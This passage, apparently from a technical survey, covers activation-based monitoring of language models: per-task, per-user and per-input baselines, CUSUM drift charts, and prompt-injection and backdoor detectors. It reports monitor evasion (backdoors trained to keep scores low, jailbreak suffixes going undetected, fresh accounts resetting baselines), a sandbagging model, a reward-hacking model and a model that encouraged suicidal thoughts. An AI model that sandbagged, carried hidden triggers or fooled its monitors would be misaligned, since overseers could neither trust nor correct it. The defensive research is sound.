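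A per-task baseline therefore helps most against attacks that don't fit the task, and an attacker who knows the task can choose an attack that fits it. This limit varies by model, since the monitor caught all the injected code on the larger Qwen model. But all the attacks tested followed fixed templates, and none was written to evade the monitor.

The reference set has to come from the application itself, because a general collection of instructions did not work for either emails or code questions. The false-positive rates of 13 to 19% exceed the researchers' 10% target, which they attribute to the small number of examples. Another likely contributor is that their procedure leaves each clean example out when it estimates the covariance between layers, but not when it estimates the means and standard deviations within each layer.

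### Two models with a contaminated baseline

LCF's main test was on backdoors. The researchers trained four models to either insult the user or refuse harmless requests whenever a trigger appeared, using seven ways of planting the trigger. Each of the 56 resulting models had its own baseline, fitted to 200 clean instructions. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the monitor missed less than 1% of triggered prompts on average, at a false-positive rate of about 15%.

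The averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B each leave out one case. In both cases, the model was supposed to insult users when one of several triggers appeared, but it also insulted them in response to clean prompts. Clean and triggered activations therefore looked nearly the same, and the monitor missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Including these cases raises the average miss rate from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 1.3% to 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B.

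The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well LCF detects dormant backdoors, since these backdoors were not dormant. For an operator, the larger averages are relevant, because someone deploying a model from an unknown source can't know in advance that it behaves normally without the trigger. Operators could easily notice insults by reading the outputs, but they might miss subtler faults.

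An attacker can also train a backdoor to keep the monitor's score low. In Llama models trained to insult users, the monitor missed 76.5% of triggered prompts for one kind of trigger under the strongest such training, but only 16.5% and 4% for two others. A version that reads a single layer missed at least 90% in all three cases, so measuring across all layers makes evasion harder.

### Clusters instead of labels

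Chen and colleagues, of ETH Zürich, tested whether clusters can replace labels. They reasoned that safe responses vary in many ways overall, but that responses close to one another vary in only a few. Their method first passes each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The set had 16,384 features, and about 50 to 230 of them were active in a typical response, depending on the model.

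The simpler of their two detectors sorts the safe responses into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means. It then selects the 25 to 400 features that are active most often across all the safe responses. A new response goes to the cluster with the nearest centre, and its anomaly score is

score = Σ |feature − cluster average|

with the sum running over the selected features only.

The table compares this detector with a single Mahalanobis baseline for all safe responses and with a supervised probe. "All features" is the same cluster detector without the selection step, using whichever number of clusters worked best. The figures are AUROCs, averaged over harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks.

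| Model | One baseline for everything | Clusters, selected features | Clusters, all features | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.781 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.766 | 0.983 |

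The cluster detector beat the single baseline on five models, though by less than 0.01 on two of them. It did clearly worse on Gemma 4. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 26% of Gemma's unsafe responses, while the single baseline caught 64%. On Ministral, the cluster detector caught 68% and the single baseline caught 46%. The supervised probe caught between 88% and 96%, depending on the model.

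The second detector learns which features to keep for each cluster separately and, on four of the models, also adjusts the autoencoder to the cluster. It scores a response by how badly the adjusted autoencoder reconstructs its activation. This fixed the failure on Gemma, where the AUROC was 0.904. At the 5% setting it caught more than the single baseline on all six models, though by only 0.1 percentage points on Gemma.

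An operator might not match these results, because the researchers chose the settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. On Ministral, the simpler detector reached an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters but only about 0.77 with 25 or 100, far below the single baseline's 0.892. An operator with only safe data would have had no basis for choosing 50.

### Clustering or feature selection

The cluster detector differs from the single baseline in using clusters, autoencoder features instead of raw activations, a selection of those features, and a sum of absolute differences instead of a Mahalanobis distance. The column for all features helps separate the effects of these changes.

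Selecting features changed the AUROC by at most 0.014 on the four smaller models, but it had a much larger effect on GPT-oss and Gemma. Without feature selection, using clusters lowered the AUROC by 0.06 on GPT-oss and 0.14 on Gemma, compared with using one baseline for all traffic. Selecting features then raised it by 0.12 on GPT-oss and 0.09 on Gemma. The gain on GPT-oss therefore came from feature selection, not clustering.

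It is harder to determine how much the clusters themselves contribute, because Chen and colleagues never ran their detector with just one cluster, and the smallest number they tried was ten. Without feature selection, going from ten clusters to the best number added about 0.04 on Llama-3, 0.03 on Ministral, Qwen3 and Gemma, and almost nothing on the other two models. With feature selection, GPT-oss did best with ten clusters, at 0.927, and dropped to 0.875 with 100.

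Another of their comparisons, between a Gaussian mixture model and the single Mahalanobis baseline, tests more directly whether using many baselines helps. The mixture describes the raw activations as several overlapping groups, each with its own mean and its own variance for every coordinate. Its AUROC averaged 0.903 on the five larger models, compared with 0.893 for the single baseline, and was the highest of any unsupervised method on Qwen3 and GPT-oss. The mixture also ignores covariances within each group, so the number of baselines isn't the only difference between the two methods, but the result is consistent with a small average benefit from using many baselines instead of one.

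The choice of features made a larger difference. On the larger models, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest of several centres averaged 0.692 with an encoder trained for the purpose and 0.806 with the sparse autoencoder.

One result counts against the idea that each cluster needs its own features. When the researchers selected the most frequently active features separately for each cluster, the average fell from 0.904 to 0.790. Learning the features for each cluster gave an average of 0.909, but that detector also scores responses differently. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe responses mostly activated the same features but at different strengths, so how often a feature is active is a weak guide to whether it will help.

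Giving each cluster its own covariance matrix did not consistently improve detection either. On the selected features, using a Mahalanobis distance within each cluster lowered the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.848 on Llama-3 and from 0.915 to 0.770 on Qwen3, but raised it slightly on GPT-oss and Gemma. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to clusters with too few examples to estimate a covariance matrix reliably.

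### Tasks that the clusters have never seen

A clustering monitor assigns every input to some cluster, even if the input belongs to none of them. Chen and colleagues tested this with two kinds of harmless data missing from the reference set, everyday passages with a choice of endings and ordinary requests for help. They set the threshold of the simpler detector so that it flagged 5% of familiar safe responses. At that threshold, it flagged 12% of the new harmless data on GPT-oss, 16% on Llama-3, 62% on Gemma and 92% on Qwen2-1.5B.

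Even on familiar data, the 5% false-alarm rate was spread unevenly across clusters. Of the 98 Llama-3 clusters with at least ten safe test responses, 71 had no false alarms. In seven others, the monitor flagged more than half of the safe responses. The same distance can be extreme in a compact cluster but ordinary in a loose one, so a single threshold produces far more false alarms on some tasks than on others.

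The clusters contain useful information that the distance leaves out. Half of the unsafe responses fell into two to nine clusters, depending on the model, and half of the new harmless ones fell into one to three different clusters. One Llama-3 cluster received 60,372 unsafe responses and 510 safe ones, so landing in it was a strong warning sign.

Chen and colleagues used this to correct the scores. They labelled 1% of the unsafe responses and 1% of the new harmless ones, then rescaled the scores within each cluster to fit the labels. The simpler detector then flagged at most 4.1% of the remaining new harmless responses. With the new harmless responses counted as normal, its AUROC rose from 0.27–0.75 to 0.96–0.99.

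The correction is impressive, but it makes the monitor depend on labelled examples of harm. One percent of the unsafe responses is about 3,000 examples, drawn from the same three collections as the test data. The corrected monitor has learned which clusters known harms and two known harmless tasks tend to fall into. A new task or a new kind of harm may fall into different ones.

A jailbreak method that searches for a suffix to stop the model from refusing succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B. The uncorrected cluster detector flagged none of them, even though the suffixes were not chosen to lower the anomaly score.

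## Building a baseline for each user or conversation

In the worked example, the detection rate was 42% with a per-task baseline and 75% when each session was compared with the same user's past sessions. No published study appears to have tested per-user baselines on activations. Alfano and colleagues' misuse monitor follows each conversation token by token, but they set its threshold on a pool of harmless conversations. The case for per-user baselines therefore rests on analogies with other fields and on experiments that followed a model through single conversations.

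### What to store for each user

A monitor that reads a single direction needs only three numbers per user and task: the count of past sessions, their average score, and a running sum for detecting slow change. After each session, the operator updates the average and can discard the score:

new average = old average + (score − old average) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier sessions. If the monitor uses whole activations, the average is a vector. With 4,096 numbers of four bytes each, it takes up 16 kilobytes per user.

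Few users have enough sessions to estimate their own covariance matrix, so all users share one. The operator subtracts each user's average from that user's sessions, pools the deviations, and computes their covariance. The divisor should be the number of sessions minus the number of users. With two sessions per user, dividing by the number of sessions instead would halve every variance estimate.

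Companies that monitor their own networks keep other records that would be useful to supplement activation baselines. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes detectors that learn which devices, applications and datasets each person uses and which hours they almost never work. If a user's activations change suddenly, knowing whether they are on a new device can help a reviewer decide whether the account was stolen or the user started a new project.

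A new user's expected score starts at the task's average, and shrinkage moves it toward the user's own average as they complete more sessions. In the worked example, the user's own average gets half the weight after one session and three quarters after three.

A real user's own average may deserve less weight. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to infer 26 psychological characteristics from three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 people. About 26% of the variance was between people and the rest was within each person. That split implies an index of individuality of √(0.74/0.26) = 1.7, above the conventional cut-off of 1.4. It also implies that a person's own average would get 26% of the weight after one post and 51% after three.

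Subtracting each forum's average hardly changed the result, so differences between forums don't explain it. Measurement noise might, because when Harry and colleagues measured the same characteristic in the same post by two methods, the scores had an average correlation of only 0.06. The scores were also inferred from text, and activations may vary differently.

### Detecting slow change with a CUSUM chart

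A threshold on single sessions or turns easily misses a small shift that persists. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which the latest score exceeds the baseline. The allowance k is usually half the smallest shift worth detecting. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. A second sum can track downward shifts in the same way.

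In this invented conversation, k is 0.5, h is 4, and the scores shift upward by about 1.5 from turn 4:

| Turn | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 5.1 (alarm) |

No single turn exceeds the 2.326 threshold from the worked example. For independent, normally distributed scores, the CUSUM with these settings gives a false alarm about once in 340 turns. A single-turn threshold with the same false-alarm rate would take 25 turns on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the CUSUM would take about 8. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-turn threshold is slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both.

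The same chart works across a user's sessions, but it needs a more accurate baseline than a single-session threshold does, because its running sum includes the baseline's error as well as any real drift. Suppose a user's average comes from ten sessions and is one standard error too low. Normal sessions then look 0.32 standard deviations too high, and false alarms come about every 56 sessions instead of every 340. If the average comes from only three sessions, false alarms come about every 20 sessions. The operator should stop updating the baseline while the sum is rising, or the drift will become part of the baseline.

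*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a CUSUM to detect jailbreaks that approach a harmful request over several turns. A classifier turns the activation before each reply into a risk score, and the CUSUM adds up how far the scores exceed the average for harmless conversations, so every conversation shares one baseline. The full system detected 88.7% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.9%. Without the CUSUM, it detected 93.8% of attacks, and detected them earlier, but with a false-positive rate of 13.8%. A stricter threshold without the CUSUM would also lower both rates, so this comparison doesn't show that accumulating evidence helped.

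*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies a detector that checks each token for the start of a false statement. Accumulating scores across tokens, as a CUSUM does, accounted for about a quarter of the reduction in detection delay, and most of the rest came from a better score for each token. Improving the score may therefore be a better first step than adding a CUSUM.

### How activations drift within a conversation

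The best evidence on drift in activations comes from Lu and colleagues. They define the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation when it answers in its usual assistant role minus its average activation when it plays other characters. The position of an activation along this axis shows how assistant-like the model's current state is.

Other language models played the user in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. In coding and writing conversations, the three monitored models stayed close to the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted well away from it, regardless of which model played the user.

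A baseline built from the first few turns would therefore raise many alarms in therapy conversations and few in coding ones. Some of those alarms would be useful. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. In a separate test, the model's position after one reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered a harmful question on the next turn. But playing an angel moved a model about as far as playing a demon, even though the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

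The latest user message strongly predicted the model's position, but explained only 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. This may be because most messages resemble the one before. If so, earlier turns are a reasonable guide until the subject changes.

To control drift, Lu and colleagues used one fixed limit for all conversations instead of a baseline for each. They calculated the limit from a large set of responses and stopped activations from moving past it. This cut harmful responses to one type of jailbreak by nearly 60% without lowering performance on standard tests. A population-wide limit may be enough when a builder already knows which activation direction matters.

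Coding conversations may be less stable than these simulations suggest. Ding, Yu and colleagues (*ContextEcho*, 2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some thousands of steps long. They paused copies of the sessions at various points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. With one representative session as context, 17 of 23 models gave noticeably less assistant-like answers than they did after meaningless filler of the same length.

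Ding and colleagues often found a change in the models' answers at the earliest point they measured, and it did not grow steadily. A per-conversation baseline that starts after that point would treat the changed behaviour as normal. However, they did not measure activations. Text from unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, so the change may be ordinary behaviour for the task.

### Where to start a conversation's baseline

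A monitor can compute a baseline before the first turn from the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) does this for a chat interface that displays how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's activations express six traits, such as empathy and toxicity. Each score is the activation's projection onto a direction for the trait, taken at the last token of the user's message. Of the 246 people who tested the interface, one group saw only the starting score, another saw scores that updated after every turn, and a control group saw none.

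The starting score can quickly become outdated. In one conversation, the empathy score started at +0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the user then asked whether to put the maximum into a retirement account, the score fell to −0.65 and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. A CUSUM that used the starting score as its baseline would have kept accumulating evidence of an anomaly after a harmless change of subject.

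The participants who saw updated scores judged the model's average scores more accurately than those who saw only the starting score. But it is unclear how well the scores describe individual replies. One participant rated the chatbot as fully empathetic when its average score was −0.38, and its replies did read as supportive. Karny and colleagues treat this as the participant's mistake, but the scores could also be wrong, since they were validated mainly against the trait levels requested in system prompts.

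A better starting point might be the average score at the same turn in other conversations on the task. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in models' outputs levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations. If activations do the same, a CUSUM with a first-turn baseline would keep accumulating even after a conversation had settled at its normal level. Subtracting the average score for turn 10 from the score at turn 10 would prevent this.

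*HoloAegis* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no fixed starting point. It keeps two moving averages of a conversation's embeddings, one that adapts quickly and one that adapts slowly, and raises an alert when they point in sufficiently different directions. The averages move back together once the conversation settles, so a change of subject causes at most a temporary alert. For the same reason, the method will miss a harmful state that has become constant.

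### A decline that starts on the first turn

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested three models in 100-turn conversations that required them to track quantities such as budgets and warehouse stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions didn't get harder. When a correct summary of the current state replaced the conversation history, accuracy stayed between 65% and 71% after turn 20.

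These conversations had no normal opening period. A baseline averaged over turns 1 to 30 would put normal accuracy at about 28%, so a later accuracy of 10% would look much less alarming than it should. Most detectors of falling accuracy could not keep false alarms at 5% with any threshold, because accuracy had also declined in the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour.

Şenol monitored accuracy and the quality of the models' text, not their activations. Some of the text signals were misleading. In GPT-4o-mini, for example, repeated answers to the same question became more similar as accuracy fell. Activations might reveal declines that don't show up in these signals, but nobody has tested this. The models are also old, and a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on the hardest questions to be suitable for the study.

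A single conversation contains little data. In Şenol's simulations, a detector could reliably find a drop in accuracy within 33 turns only if the drop was at least about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations at the same turn lowered the smallest detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. A fault that affects many conversations is therefore easier to find by comparing conversations at the same turn than by comparing each one with its own past.

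### Insider-threat detection

Companies look for employees who misuse legitimate access, for example by copying confidential files before they leave. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) trained a language model on simulated activity logs of ordinary workers. The anomaly score for a day is how poorly the model predicts that day's log. Each log contains records of what the worker did and profile fields, such as the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality.

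The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing days of misuse from normal days:

| Fields that count toward the score | Compared with all workers' normal days | Compared with the same worker's normal days |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

When all fields were included, the score partly reflected who the worker was rather than what they had done. The usual evaluation doesn't reveal this because 99.53% of its comparisons are between days of two different workers.

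These results only weakly support personal baselines. The last column approximates what the detector could achieve if it subtracted each worker's usual score. Doing so would add only 0.01 to 0.02 to the AUROC, while removing the profile fields adds about 0.17. If an activation monitor's score depends on who the user is, its builder may gain more by finding directions that depend less on identity. However, simulated workers may differ from one another less than real ones do.

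The comparison group also affected the explanations for alarms. Angdembay looked for internal features that were more active on days of misuse than in a reference group. In one dataset, changing the reference group or giving each worker equal weight replaced many of the selected features. Among workers not used to select the original features, those features were active on only 14 of 73 days of misuse, and all 14 came from two workers. An operator investigating alarms should therefore check whether a feature describes the misuse or just a few users.

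### Athletes with a reason to manipulate their baseline

The Athlete Biological Passport applies personal baselines to people who may be trying to defeat them. Under World Anti-Doping Agency rules, testers take blood from an athlete repeatedly and track markers such as haemoglobin concentration. The limits for each marker start from a population's range and narrow as the athlete's results accumulate. A result outside the athlete's 99% range leads to an expert review, not an automatic ban.

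The passport can miss small doses. In 2011, Michael Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers injections of EPO, a drug that increases red blood cell production, twice a week for up to 12 weeks. The total amount of haemoglobin in their bodies rose by about 10%, but the passport software flagged none of them during the treatment.

An activation monitor can check every session, which gives it an advantage over the athlete biological passport, because athletes can dope between tests. But unlike an athlete, an attacker can discard a history that has become too suspicious by opening a new account. Attackers can also use spare accounts to learn how quickly they can change their behaviour without raising an alarm.

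### New accounts and misuse from the first day

A new account has only the task's baseline, so in the worked example the monitor catches 42% of anomalies in the first session. An attacker who opens a new account for each attack keeps detection at that rate. First sessions may be unusual in harmless ways, for example because people are trying out features, so operators could compare new accounts with other accounts' first sessions. They will also need pooled thresholds until each user has enough history.

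Users who misuse the model from their first session present a different problem, because shrinkage gradually makes their misuse look normal. If every session contains the anomaly, the chance of detecting it in the next session falls quickly:

| Earlier sessions, all anomalous | Detection rate for the next session |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 2% |

The operator therefore has to keep comparing the user's average with other users' averages, a comparison that had a 70% chance of detecting such a user after ten sessions. A low personal anomaly score should never cancel an alarm from the per-task baseline.

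### Shared accounts

When people share an account, its baseline mixes their habits. Suppose two colleagues use an account equally, and their normal sessions have average scores of −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.05 flags 1% of their combined normal sessions. If an anomaly adds 3 to a session's score, the monitor catches it 83% of the time for the higher-scoring colleague but only 15% of the time for the other. The average is 49%, compared with 75% for separate baselines. Nearly all the false alarms come from the higher-scoring colleague.

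When several people share an account, an operator could try to separate them by clustering the account's sessions. *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) reports that a neural network matched short browsing sessions to the right person with 89.8% accuracy, while linear models reached 30.5%. The models also used demographic data, which probably made the task easier. These results are about web browsing, but they suggest that simple averages may not be enough to separate the users.

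A business account may serve thousands of customers through one product. The account's average activations reflect the product more than any one customer, so they are in effect a per-task baseline. A per-user baseline requires the business to send a separate identifier for each customer.

### Changes of work and stolen accounts

Suppose a developer asks for help with her first cover letter, and the normal average for cover letters is 3 higher than for her programming work. A baseline built only from her programming sessions will flag the harmless request 75% of the time. Separate baselines for each of her tasks would avoid this, but each would be built from only a small part of her history.

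A compromise is to subtract the task's average activations from each of a user's sessions, then average the remainders across all her sessions. The monitor can then use her whole history to evaluate her first cover letter. This works only if she differs from other users in roughly the same way on every task. If she doesn't, the monitor should rely more on the baseline for cover letters until she has a history of writing them.

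Stolen accounts should be the best case for a personal baseline, because the thief's behaviour suddenly replaces the owner's. *AI-based Identity Fraud Detection* (2025) reviewed research on unusual user behaviour and found that account takeover was the most common application. Privacy rules and legitimate changes in users' behaviour were among the open problems those studies mentioned most often.

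An account thief and an owner who has started a new project can produce similar activations. An unfamiliar device is some evidence of theft, but people who change jobs often get a new laptop at the same time. An operator can ask for a fresh login before taking stronger action, since this barely inconveniences the real owner. A fresh login won't stop an owner who has started to misuse the account.

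### The privacy of stored baselines

Stored activations can reveal the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under standard assumptions about how models are built and trained, two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at the last token. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at every token position. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the stored activation, then does the same for each later token. Anyone with the model and a full set of these activations can therefore recover the conversation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies using gradients to search for the text instead.

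Storing only the last token's activation is safer but not completely safe. That activation identifies the prompt in principle, though Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. Their algorithm doesn't apply directly to an average over many sessions, because the average is not the activation of any one prompt. But after a user's first session, the average is just that session's activation.

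Even a long-term average can reveal sensitive information. Running a linear probe on a user's average activation gives the same result as running it on every session and averaging the scores. Someone who obtains the stored vectors could therefore estimate a user's average score for distress or political opinions with a suitable linear probe, if one exists, even if the operator never measured these. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025) uses activations to predict psychological characteristics of the people who wrote the text.

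To limit this risk, an operator can store scores along a few chosen directions instead of whole activations, and keep a new user's first sessions only as part of the task's average. But the monitor can't later detect personal changes in other directions. A per-conversation baseline carries less risk because the operator can delete it when the conversation ends.

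## Comparing an input with a counterpart of itself

A per-input baseline works for a new account, but it can only detect anomalies that the counterpart lacks. An operator can produce a counterpart by stopping before the outside text, running the same text through another model, or rewording the input.

### Before and after the outside text

Abdelnabi and colleagues released TaskTracker in 2024 to detect instructions planted in emails, web pages and other outside text. It has four steps:

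1. Put the user's request into a template that ends by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. Record the activation at the last token.
2. Add the outside text to the request, put both into the same template, and record the activation again.
3. Subtract the earlier activation from the later one to get the difference Δ.
4. Feed Δ to a logistic regression, which outputs the probability that the outside text contains an instruction:

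p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · Δ + b)))

The model never writes the list. The template is meant to make the last activation reflect the model's instructions, and it ensures both activations come from the same final word.

TaskTracker is a supervised probe. It learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, of which 418,110 are clean passages and as many contain an injected task. An anomaly detector fitted only to the activation differences that clean pages produce would need no examples of injected tasks, but it would also flag any harmless page that changed the activation in an unusual way.

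Subtracting one activation from the other removes much of the variation between requests, which should reduce the number of examples the classifier needs. It adds no new information, since a logistic regression given both activations could learn to subtract them. TaskTracker reached an AUROC of 0.9986 with only 5% of the training data, about 40,000 examples. To find out how much of this performance is due to subtraction, an operator can train the same classifier on the later activation alone.

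### What the difference responds to

The injected tasks in the training set were trivia questions, simple language tasks and everyday instructions. The test set used jailbreaks, malicious questions and coding tasks. The AUROC at each model's best layer was still between 0.994 and 0.999 for all six models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

High scores like these do not by themselves show that a probe detects malicious content. The probe may be separating clean inputs from attacked ones by length, position or visual appearance. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) reached this conclusion in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, which examined a probe for injections in an agent that operates a computer. TaskTracker's test had a similar weakness, because the clean passages came from one dataset and many of the injected ones came from another.

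Two matched tests on Phi-3 3.8B, a small Microsoft model, are more reassuring. In one, the injected task was a second question about the same passage, so the topic didn't change. The AUROC was 0.999 in the middle layers. In the other, the clean passages also contained the injected questions, but as part of ordinary prose, for example after the words "you may be wondering". The AUROC was only about 0.6 in the early layers, but at least 0.989 from the middle layer onward. Activations in those later layers evidently differ depending on whether a question is addressed to the model or merely appears in the text.

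Unfamiliar text is a bigger problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested on a private set of about 13,000 examples, which included very long documents, several languages, code and subtly worded injections. On Phi-3 14B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.934. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. If the clean and injected scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, these figures correspond to detection rates of 92%, 42% and 82% at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is a good reason for operators to include examples from their own traffic in the training set.

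### Injections that succeed and injections that fail

TaskTracker can detect an injected instruction but can't tell whether the model will follow it, because the distances between activations were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task. This behavior suits an operator who wants to stop the agent whenever outside text contains instructions, but it also produces alarms for attacks that would have failed.

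More worryingly, a detector might work best on the attacks that fail. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested this with five detectors, not including TaskTracker, on two recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For each model they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, and counted an attack as successful if the model's reply materially followed the injected instruction. The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors.

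| Detector | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield, the method most similar to TaskTracker, is a linear classifier on the last token's activation. It is also trained on inputs labeled as clean or injected, but it doesn't subtract a baseline. On both models, it was worse at detecting successful attacks than failed ones, possibly because an attack succeeds when the model treats the injected instruction as legitimate, which may leave less trace of an injection in the activation.

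This explanation does not fully account for the exposure probe, which ranked successful attacks higher even though its labels also record only whether the agent has encountered an injection. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's request, which is closer to what an attacker needs to achieve. Gupta and Tembey adapted all five methods to a single prompt format, so their results may not apply to the original versions. But anyone who deploys TaskTracker on a current model should measure its detection rate on successful attacks separately.

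*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that tested TaskTracker and other defences against human attackers. The 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. They knew which defences they faced and could keep trying without penalty. The organisers set each classifier's false-positive rate below 5%.

Many of the attack emails resembled ordinary business mail, and text classifiers caught only 60 to 68% of attacks. The attacks that the defences caught had made the assistant send the message much more often than the attacks they missed. Disguising an instruction apparently makes the model less likely to follow it, as the TaskTracker paper predicted. This is some reason to monitor the model's response to a text instead of the text itself.

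### The cost of the second activation, and agents that read many pages

With the template, TaskTracker needs two extra passes, a short one over the request and a longer one over the request and the outside text. The model doesn't generate text in either pass, so they take much less compute than a reply. Without the template, TaskTracker needs no extra passes, because the model already computes both activations while it reads the input. On Mistral 7B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.999 without the template, so it makes sense to try this version first.

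TaskTracker's experiments involved one request followed by one block of text. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) notes that most research on detecting injections from activations covers single-turn chat or instructions in the user's own prompt. An agent, however, may open twenty pages in one session. If the monitor compares only the activations before and after the latest page, an instruction on an earlier page affects both, and its effect largely cancels. If it compares the latest activation with the original request's, the difference includes the harmless effects of all twenty pages. The operator can avoid both problems by scoring each page as it arrives and keeping any alarm active for the rest of the session.

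### The same text in a second model

Comparing a text with its own prefix is poorly suited to detecting a backdoor whose trigger is in the user's request, because the trigger is present both before and after the outside text is added. A second model that lacks the backdoor is a better counterpart, but two models differ in many harmless ways, and these differences can hide the one caused by the backdoor.

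*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* removes most of the harmless differences first:

1. Choose a public model, the anchor, that is probably free of the hidden behaviour. It should preferably belong to the same family as the suspect model.
2. Run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts and save its activations. The researchers took prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.
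3. Train a copy of the anchor to reproduce those activations. The result is the reference model.
4. Run each new prompt through both models and add up the differences between their activations.

The training in step 3 minimises this quantity, averaged over the prompts x:

loss(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖² / ‖h_sus(x)‖²

Here h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the reference and the suspect at one layer, and the sum runs over the layers. Activation norms grow in deeper layers, so without the division the deepest layers would dominate the sum.

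The score in step 4 can use the lengths of the differences, but the researchers usually got a clearer separation from the angles:

score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x)))

The score is 0 when both activations point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. The method depends on the ordinary prompts not containing the trigger, so that the reference learns how the suspect handles normal text but not the hidden behaviour. If the behaviour also occurs on ordinary prompts, the reference learns to copy it and the difference disappears.

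### Results on 518 groups of prompts

The researchers designed the method for an auditor who has received a model and wants to know whether it hides something. They had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts covering ordinary topics, plus a few groups close to known triggers, and used the same groups for all twelve suspect models. A group's score is the average over its prompts. The table gives two results for the angle score:

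- **Ranking quality** is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first, in order of relevance. The figure in brackets is the average for a random order.
- **The z-scores** state how many standard deviations a set of prompts lies above harmless ones. "Near misses" resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Suspect models | Ranking quality (random) | z-score with trigger | z-score for near misses |
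|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models with backdoors | 0.40–0.85 (0.17–0.31) | 7 to 205 | 0.5 to 33 |
| Sandbagging (Gemma 2) | 0.87 (0.17) | 26 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacking (OLMo 3) | 1.00 (0.14) | 22 | 8.6 |
| Censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 (0.16) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

One backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1, and the group that expressed an obsession with other fictional franchises had a z-score of 2.7. From these scores, an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have worked out roughly what triggered it.

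Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The Gemma model answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. The group of ordinary questions without the password had a z-score of 12.7. This result is useful because it is hard to tell from the answers alone whether a model is weak or holding back.

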